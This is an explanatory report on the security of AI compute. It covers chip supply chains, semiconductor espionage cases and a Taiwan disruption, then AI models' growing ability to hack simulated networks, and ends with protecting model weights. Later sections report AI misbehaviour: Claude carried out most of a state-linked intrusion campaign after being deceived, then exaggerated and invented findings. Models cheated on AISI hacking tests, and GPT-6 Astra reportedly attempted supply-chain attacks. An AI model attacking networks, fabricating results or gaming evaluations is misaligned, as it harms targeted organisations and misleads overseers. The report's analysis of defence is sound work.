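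China's 2024 plan for a national computing network includes more than 300 new data centres that combine commercial and military functions, according to FPRI. An enemy would struggle to disable so many sites at once, but mixing the two functions would give it a military reason to attack buildings that also serve civilians.

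## How exposed is chip manufacturing to spies and disruption?

A long stoppage at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, would cut off new chips for nearly every leading AI developer. The most serious threat is a war or blockade around Taiwan. Espionage is far more common, and courts in several countries have convicted people of stealing chipmakers' secrets. However, making working chips takes much more than stolen documents.

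### Where AI chips come from

As of January 2026, 94 per cent of US GPU imports came from Taiwan, according to Chmura, an American economics consultancy. Taiwan's TSMC depends on ASML's lithography machines, and three companies make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. Packaging accounted for 15 per cent, and the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, for only 13 or 14 per cent. These shares are a poor measure of importance, because a chip missing any one of these parts is useless.

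TSMC is building a second base in Arizona. Its first fab there began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of Blackwell chips made at the site. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging then, so Arizona could not have supplied finished AI chips by itself. In early 2026, TSMC planned to start production at a second, more advanced Arizona fab in 2027. It has promised $165 billion for the whole site, including packaging plants. TSMC still introduces its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan first.

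### Huawei's separate supply chain

China's main alternative is Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so in computing power the totals are equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

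*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also puts the share at 4 per cent for 2026, using more generous assumptions about Huawei's production, and forecasts a fall to 2 per cent in 2027.

Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines. Its best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows that memory is the tighter limit for now.

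| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile this year. Engineers who took apart a 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor dies made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei depends on foreign suppliers more than it appears to, though that dependence is shrinking.

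### Why a stolen recipe is not enough

A chip factory holds three main kinds of secret. Chip layouts show how a circuit works, but engineers fit each layout to one foundry's process, so another foundry would have to adapt it. Process recipes set out the temperatures, gases, timings and machine settings for hundreds of steps. Machine designs are the hardest for a thief to use. An extreme-ultraviolet machine has about 100,000 parts, and some of the most important, such as its mirrors, come from suppliers with their own secrets.

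The value of a recipe depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a chip, which gives:

**Y = e^(−A × D)**

Y is the yield, A is the area of the die in square centimetres, and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The 910C's dies measure about 6.65 square centimetres each. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 51 per cent of them would work. With 0.3, only 14 per cent would. (These defect rates are invented, and real yields are higher because designers include spare circuits.)

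Two factories could follow the same recipe and get those two different results. Engineers lower the defect rate over months of production by tracing faults to causes such as a worn valve or an impure chemical, and most of what they learn applies only to their own machines. Making the dies smaller also reduces losses from defects. Huawei shrank the dies for its Ascend 950 to about 4 square centimetres, and Epoch AI suggests it probably did so to raise the yield. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the change would raise the yield from 14 to 30 per cent.

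A stolen recipe still saves a chipmaker many failed experiments. It is most useful to a company that already has a fab, similar machines and experienced staff. SMIC and the Chinese memory maker CXMT fit that description better than almost any other company, so China has more to gain from chipmaking secrets than one might expect given how hard they are to use.

### The TSMC prosecutions

The best-documented theft concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its newest at the time. (The number is a label for a generation of technology and does not measure any part of the chip.) The main defendant had left TSMC for the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. From August 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops, then photographed the screens with his phone, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another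 engineer, who had no access to the database, borrowed unsuspecting colleagues' passwords and sent him more photographs.

In the TSMC leak case, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced the main defendant to ten years in April 2026 and the second engineer to six. Two others received three years and two years. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the first two defendants' appeals, making their sentences final. *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026) reports that a Tokyo Electron employee who admitted destroying evidence received a ten-month suspended sentence.

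The court also fined Tokyo Electron's local unit NT$150 million, about $4.8 million. The company says no confidential data leaked, according to Chen's *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*. The Standard reports that prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron win more orders from TSMC. Taiwan therefore used its national security law to punish what looks like commercial espionage for a Japanese supplier. The case prosecutors described involved no Chinese buyer.

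In a second case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager in July 2026 for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network linked to the Chinese military.

### ASML and the memory makers

Other chip companies have had similar losses, with mixed results in court.

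| Company robbed | Who took the secrets | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Former employees who founded XTAL, a rival in California | $845 million judgment against XTAL in 2019, after it had gone bankrupt |
| ASML and others | A Russian engineer who passed files to Russia | Three years in prison, Rotterdam, July 2025 |
| Samsung | A former manager who leaked memory technology to CXMT | Seven years at first instance, Seoul, February 2025 |
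| Samsung | Ten people accused of leaking a newer memory process to CXMT | Indicted in December 2025 |
| SK Hynix | A Chinese employee who printed thousands of pages before joining Huawei | 18 months at first instance, 2024 |
| Micron | The Taiwanese foundry UMC, allegedly for China's Fujian Jinhua | UMC pleaded guilty and paid $60 million in 2020; a US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 |

Some of these cases were less like state espionage than they sound. XTAL had Chinese connections, but ASML rejected the idea that it was the victim of a national conspiracy. In 2023 ASML disclosed that an employee in China had taken data about its technology, but said the loss was not material to its business.

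The accusations over Samsung's memory technology matter most for AI, because Huawei now depends on CXMT for its HBM. In the 2025 indictment, prosecutors say one researcher copied out hundreds of process steps by hand. Software that flags large file transfers would not have caught that, or someone photographing a screen at TSMC. If the accusations are true, stolen knowledge may be helping to increase China's supply of HBM, the tightest limit on its AI chip production, although CXMT still makes far too little to catch up.

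Court cases, of course, count only the thieves who got caught.

### Hackers in the chip industry

Hackers can look for the same secrets from abroad. In July 2025 the security company Proofpoint reported that three groups it linked to China had sent deceptive emails to about 15 to 20 organisations between March and June. Most of the targets were in Taiwan's chip industry. One group posed as graduates looking for work and used hijacked university accounts to write to recruiters, who routinely open CVs from strangers. Another approached investment analysts who study the industry. Proofpoint did not establish that any of the attempts led to theft.

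The Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported in 2020 that hackers it traced to China had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies over two years and taken source code and chip designs.

American agencies have targeted Chinese hardware companies as well. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters, partly to find ways to spy through the equipment Huawei sold. The US government says it does not steal trade secrets to help American companies compete. Even if that is true, an agency that wants to know how many chips China can make would have good reason to spy on Huawei or SMIC.

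### The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

In the autumn of 2026, American news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The woman, Alice Huang, is an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of involvement in smuggling Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang resigned in mid-November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

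Huang told House lawmakers on 1 December that he had not believed she was a spy and did not think he had given her confidential information, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026). He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Xinhua, a Chinese state media outlet, reports that the FBI has assessed that US intelligence does not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Beijing has dismissed the reports as a smear.

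Nvidia said its board was confident that Huang's return "poses no national security risk". The board based this on input from senior levels of the US government, and its independent directors are still investigating. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement the day before. The government was therefore not a neutral source. Senators have since raised the possibility of subpoenaing board members, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

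Nothing made public so far shows that Nvidia lost any technology. In *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction*, CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that evidence of an attempted intelligence operation would not be evidence of theft or of a failure of export controls. It also warns against dismissing the allegations because some people find them politically useful. If a spy had got close to Nvidia's chief executive, they would most likely have learned about product plans and who was getting scarce chips. Nvidia does not make its own chips, and TSMC holds the process recipes.

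### If Taiwan stopped

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output. This is the worst of five scenarios, and Bloomberg Economics did not think war was imminent.

A blockade of Taiwan could stop its fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, burns natural gas for much of its electricity, and keeps only a couple of weeks' supply of gas. Fabs also need imported helium. A sudden loss of power spoils many of the wafers in production, and engineers then have to recalibrate the machines before they can resume.

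Such a disruption would halt growth in AI computing capacity, but chips already in data centres would keep running. The lost growth would be very large, because Nvidia alone is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the 17.1 million that all the major designers together had supplied by the end of 2025.

It would not quickly put China ahead. If 72 per cent of those 17.1 million ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, the gap was about 10.6 million. At Huawei's 2026 rate of production, China would need:

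**10.6 million ÷ 0.88 million a year ≈ 12 years**

Huawei would probably expand in that time, and old chips wear out, so the actual time could be much shorter. But the estimate suggests that China would be unwise to attack Taiwan's fabs to win the AI race. If China mainly wanted to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, it might still think an attack worthwhile, because freezing American compute at its present level could be enough.

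### Which country is more exposed?

Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the US economy. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other, and modelled a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies.

The tables matter because most industries buy chips inside other products. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 per cent of its revenue on chips and 10 per cent on electronic parts, and chips make up 30 per cent of the value of those parts. Its true dependence is 2 + (10 × 0.3), or 5 per cent. The standard calculation does this for all industries at once:

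**Total chip content = c + cA + cA² + … = c(I − A)⁻¹**

Here c lists the chips each industry buys directly per dollar of output, A is the table of what industries buy from one another, and I is the identity matrix. Each term goes one step further back along the supply chain.

China probably scores worse because it assembles so much of the world's electronics. It also fared worse in an older report, commissioned in 2022 by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. The report suggested that a blockade of Taiwan could cut output by 11 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in China, according to an account of New York Times reporting on Finviz, a financial site. China's loss would be only about 1.5 times the American one, but lost output from a blockade is a different measure from the scores.

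Both estimates cover whole economies. More factory workers would lose their jobs in China, but the United States may well lose more in frontier AI, because American developers depend on TSMC for nearly all their new chips, while China has at least a small supply of its own.

### Smaller shocks

Small mistakes can stop a chip factory. In August 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's machines after staff installed software on a new tool without checking it properly. Production took about three days to recover fully, and TSMC expected to lose around 3 per cent of that quarter's revenue. The virus was a variant of WannaCry, which had been circulating for more than a year, and nobody had aimed it at TSMC. Six months later a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats the wafers, cost the company about $550 million in sales. A saboteur at a chemical supplier could cause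 a similar loss that would look like an accident.

Governments can also cut supplies on purpose. More than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, and China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even this small share of purchases could include things that chipmakers cannot buy elsewhere. The United States and its allies, in turn, control machines, spare parts and servicing that Chinese fabs still need.

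A dispute over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 showed how quickly a shortage of cheap chips can disrupt manufacturing. The Dutch government froze the company's operations, citing risks to European technology, according to Caixin Global's *Trade war deepens as US and China open new fronts* (2025). Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, and within weeks carmakers were cutting production for lack of chips. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that Chinese overproduction of older types of chip like these could drive other makers out of business. AI servers also need many ordinary chips, for example to regulate their power supply.

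### Could somebody tamper with the chips?

A saboteur could also hide a malicious circuit in a chip without delaying its delivery. University of Michigan researchers demonstrated this in 2016 by having a simple processor made with a tiny circuit that did nothing until a program repeated an unusual pattern of operations, then gave that program full control. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss such a trigger. An AI chip has tens of billions more transistors among which to hide one, but the saboteur would still need access to the layout or the masks.

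The evidence of tampering during delivery is firmer. The Snowden documents included photographs of NSA staff opening packages of network equipment to install surveillance devices before sending the packages on. By contrast, nobody has produced physical evidence for Bloomberg's 2018 report that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards, and the companies concerned denied it.

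China's suspicions about Nvidia's H20 chip grew out of calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. China's internet regulator cited those calls when it questioned the company in July 2025. Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden functions and argued that hackers would eventually learn how to use a built-in kill switch.

A location check need not include a kill switch. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

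**Maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2**

A reply that takes 2 milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, however good its connection. Smugglers can only slow a reply down, but they could extract the key and answer from a device in Singapore. An honest owner with a slow connection might also look suspicious.

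In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Smugglers would not install it, so supporters want to make the check compulsory. Part of the objection is that whoever runs the servers would have to be trusted with the rough locations of large numbers of AI chips. That information would be useful for enforcing export rules, but also for choosing targets.

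Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. Huawei stood to gain from that, so the regulators may have genuinely distrusted the chip, wanted to help Huawei, or both.

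## How far do AI models themselves make intrusion easier?

The most capable AI models can now find unknown software flaws and carry out most of an intrusion by themselves. In November 2026, one took over a well-secured simulated company network in every attempt, at a median cost of $168. Such models make it cheaper to attack the data centres that produce them, though they also help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them. There appears to be no public test of such a model against a real data centre's security team.

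Models gain much of this ability without their developers aiming for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working unsupervised, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A model that can find mistakes in its user's code can also find them in other people's, so cheaper coding assistants may also lower the cost of hacking.

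AISI tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is about sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated that the length doubled every 8 months, or grew less than threefold a year. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend. They solved so many tasks that the tests could no longer measure them well, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports.

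### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

AISI also has models attempt whole attacks on simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The designers deliberately left a route through the network, included no active defenders, and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms.

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on this network. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The table also includes results from AISI's earlier tests.

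| Model | Date | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models | As of July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

K3 got about as far in July as Opus 4.6 had in February. It completed the attack in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. An attacker could afford to fail repeatedly, because at Moonshot's prices ten attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost about $900, if 90 per cent of the input came from the cache and 2 per cent of the tokens were output. On a guarded network, however, each attempt would give the owner another chance to notice the attack.

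The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The highest level is running the attacker's own code on the target, which K3 did not manage for any flaw and the best American models managed for 20 on average. The Decoder reports that K3 scored 32 per cent and the American models 76 per cent when partial progress is counted. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent by September.

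For an ordinary attacker, the gap is smaller than these scores suggest. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but those safeguards block much of this work for paying customers. K3 attempted all of the attacks despite its safeguards, and anyone can download it.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network follows many recommended security practices and contains no deliberate route for an attacker. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrator control of the research section. AISI expected the network to remain difficult for much longer than it did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models solved it on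 the first try.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence of reliability, since a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would manage them only about once in twenty tries:

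**0.78¹² ≈ 0.05**

The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no security team watched them or responded. One group of Windows protections was off because it worked badly with the simulation software, and the machines lacked the latest updates. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once inside a network than of how easily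 it can get in. AISI plans to test the two separately.

Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so it offered fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

### What an alert security team changes

In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA described a test in which its team attacked two organisations in the same way at the same time. At a water company, staff disconnected infected machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At a government services body nobody responded, and the testers eventually read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026).

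Accounts differ on how much the quick reactions achieved. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the reactions stopped the attempts from going further, but IntelFusions reports that the testers took over the whole Windows network at both organisations. Even so, a team that reacts within 20 minutes would have many chances to interrupt a 15-hour attack, provided the attack sets off an alarm.

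Zero Energy also had a narrower goal than a real theft or act of sabotage. A thief with administrator control of a developer's network would still have to find the weights and move a terabyte or more out unnoticed, and a saboteur would have to reach the machinery. The closest published test of reaching machinery is probably AISI's Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved it three times out of ten. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower had no active defenders.

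Real products are harder for models to attack than simulations. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top tier, called Elite. Scores can mislead because models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a weakness in the test. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

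### The espionage campaign of 2025

Spies were using AI models in real intrusions before any model had solved these networks. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a handful of successful break-ins.

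Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote and ran the attacks, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as security staff doing legitimate tests.

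Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

Critics objected that outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic did not say how it had identified the hackers or name the targets, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson condemned "accusations made without evidence". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems, and Daniel Card, who also works in security, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that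 those issuing such warnings wanted regulation that would suit them (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*).

Others accepted the outline but doubted that the AI was as autonomous as claimed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the errors pointed to advanced automation under human direction. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but the AI's coordination of them was new and worrying.

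The objections are strongest against Anthropic's claims that the attackers were linked to the Chinese state and that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company based its estimate partly on the speed and number of requests, which can show that software did most of the work but not who made the difficult decisions. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods and campaigns, describes the link to China only as "likely". Anthropic had much better evidence of what Claude did, because it could see the requests and the answers.

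Later events make the general picture easier to believe. In September 2026 Anthropic said that criminals and state-backed hackers were increasingly using AI to carry out large parts of their attacks, often with people only overseeing the work (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). This is again Anthropic's own account, but in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Many of the attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models.

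The attacks that the NCSC describes exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, stayed hidden in some American networks for at least five years. AI has so far made common attacks faster and cheaper, but there is much less public evidence that it can carry out long, hidden intrusions like those of the best state hackers.

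### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in its core in October. The NCSC's chief executive gave these figures in a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

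Whether this leaves a network safer depends on who gets to each flaw first. Suppose a system has N flaws, an attacker has a chance g of finding any given one, and its owner has already repaired a share r of them. The chance that the attacker finds at least one usable flaw is about:

**P = 1 − (1 − g × (1 − r))ᴺ**

In an invented example with 30 flaws, a 5 per cent chance of finding each, and no repairs, P is 79 per cent. If AI raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 50 per cent, the owner has to repair 90 per cent of the flaws to keep P at 79 per cent. Repairing 98 per cent would lower it to 26 per cent. In practice, one flaw is rarely enough to get through several layers of defence. AI can therefore favour the owner over the attacker, but only if the owner repairs nearly all the flaws.

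A fix also protects a system only once the owner installs it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded to Zero Energy by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours. Updating that quickly is difficult in a data centre, where updating a cooling controller may mean stopping the equipment it runs, and where thousands of servers may have the same flawed management chip.

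Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to act alone (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a cluster causes the kind of disruption a saboteur would want.

### How much time does restricted release buy?

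Anthropic and OpenAI try to give defenders a head start by limiting who can use their models that are best at hacking. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. The company reserves the version with fewer restrictions for approved security specialists and monitors how they use it.

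The head start is of little use to defenders without access. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the NSA, which both carries out and prevents intrusions, could use the model at that point, but CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure, could not. Safeguards on public models can also obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face found after the July attack, which The Decoder attributes to OpenAI models acting autonomously.

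Open-weight models limit how long any head start can last. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot ban anyone or withdraw the model.

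GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026. If the delay stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match it between about January and April 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of 2026, and K3's failure to run code in any ExploitBench task is a reason to expect a longer wait. A data centre takes around two years to build, so one now under construction will probably open when many more attackers have such models.

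Until then, the United States has the advantage. American agencies can use stronger hacking models than any that China is publicly known to have, so Chinese data centres may be attacked with more capable models than their owners use to check for flaws. Stealing the weights of a leading American model would remove much of China's disadvantage.

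## What would it take to secure a data centre against a state?

No commercial AI data centre is known to be able to withstand a top-priority operation by a major state. A site that only runs finished models could perhaps be built to that standard today. A site for training models would also need new chips, new buildings and slower ways of working, and developers would have to start work on it years in advance.

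### Five levels of security

RAND matches each security level to a class of attacker. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, software updates, access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, outside security tests |
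| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | Few central copies, approval by several people, monitoring of staff |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers |

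RAND says a system at any of the first four security levels will "likely" stop the class of attacker that level is meant for. It is more cautious about the fifth level, SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by the attackers it is meant for.

The higher levels rely on independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a chance f of defeating any one layer, the chance of defeating all n is:

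**P = fⁿ**

If layers of security were independent and an attacker had an even chance against each, the attacker would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four layers 6 per cent and eight layers 0.4 per cent. Real layers are rarely that independent, since one bribed administrator or one flawed chip may defeat several at once. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for a gap in another, so excellent software won't help if a visitor can walk out with a backup disk.

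The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Where do the developers stand?

American developers have published promises about securing future models more often than assessments of their present security. According to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Google DeepMind planned in 2025 to reach SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover attacks by organised criminals or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company's security may have been better than it promised.

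The best outside estimate is an informal one from Thiergart's May 2025 talk, *Security*, which put most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, and Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 study. Both know the field well and want companies to spend more on security. Their assessments are more than a year old. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, likewise found that data centres were not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers.

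None of these assessments covers Chinese developers. Most of these developers publish their weights and so have less to guard, but they still need to protect unreleased models and research and prevent tampering with training runs. RAND notes that keeping weights secret is much harder in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. A Chinese developer could hardly refuse Beijing access to a model, although that is little guide to how well it could keep out the NSA.

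### What the main protections do

The simplest protection is to keep fewer copies of the weights. RAND treats this as a precondition for many other controls, because a company cannot protect backups it has lost track of. According to Thiergart, some weights were still on researchers' own laptops in 2025. Developers can also let staff use a model through software that returns answers or measurements but has no command for copying the weights. This hinders dishonest employees and anyone who has stolen an employee's password. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access into the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

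Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted copy in a sealed part of the hardware that the server's operating system and administrators cannot read. Before the owner of the weights releases the key, the hardware sends a signed statement identifying itself and the software it is running. Irregular points out that a cloud company can then run a model without having to be trusted with the contents. The method protects against a hacked server or a dishonest operator, but not against a flaw in the approved software, and commercial versions are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

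Separating networks makes it harder for an intruder who has broken into the office computers to reach the weights. A data diode goes further by carrying data in only one direction, for example through an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A diode pointing into a site can deliver software updates, but a malicious program inside cannot send anything back through it. A diode pointing out can carry security logs to a monitoring centre without giving anyone there a way in. A site that answers users still needs a path out, and a thief could try to send the weights through it.

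Staff vetting and two-person rules guard against attackers who already have access. If one employee in a hundred were willing to help a thief, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be willing about once in 10,000 times. A spy agency would try to get two willing employees paired together, so companies also need to rotate the pairs and watch for unusual behaviour.

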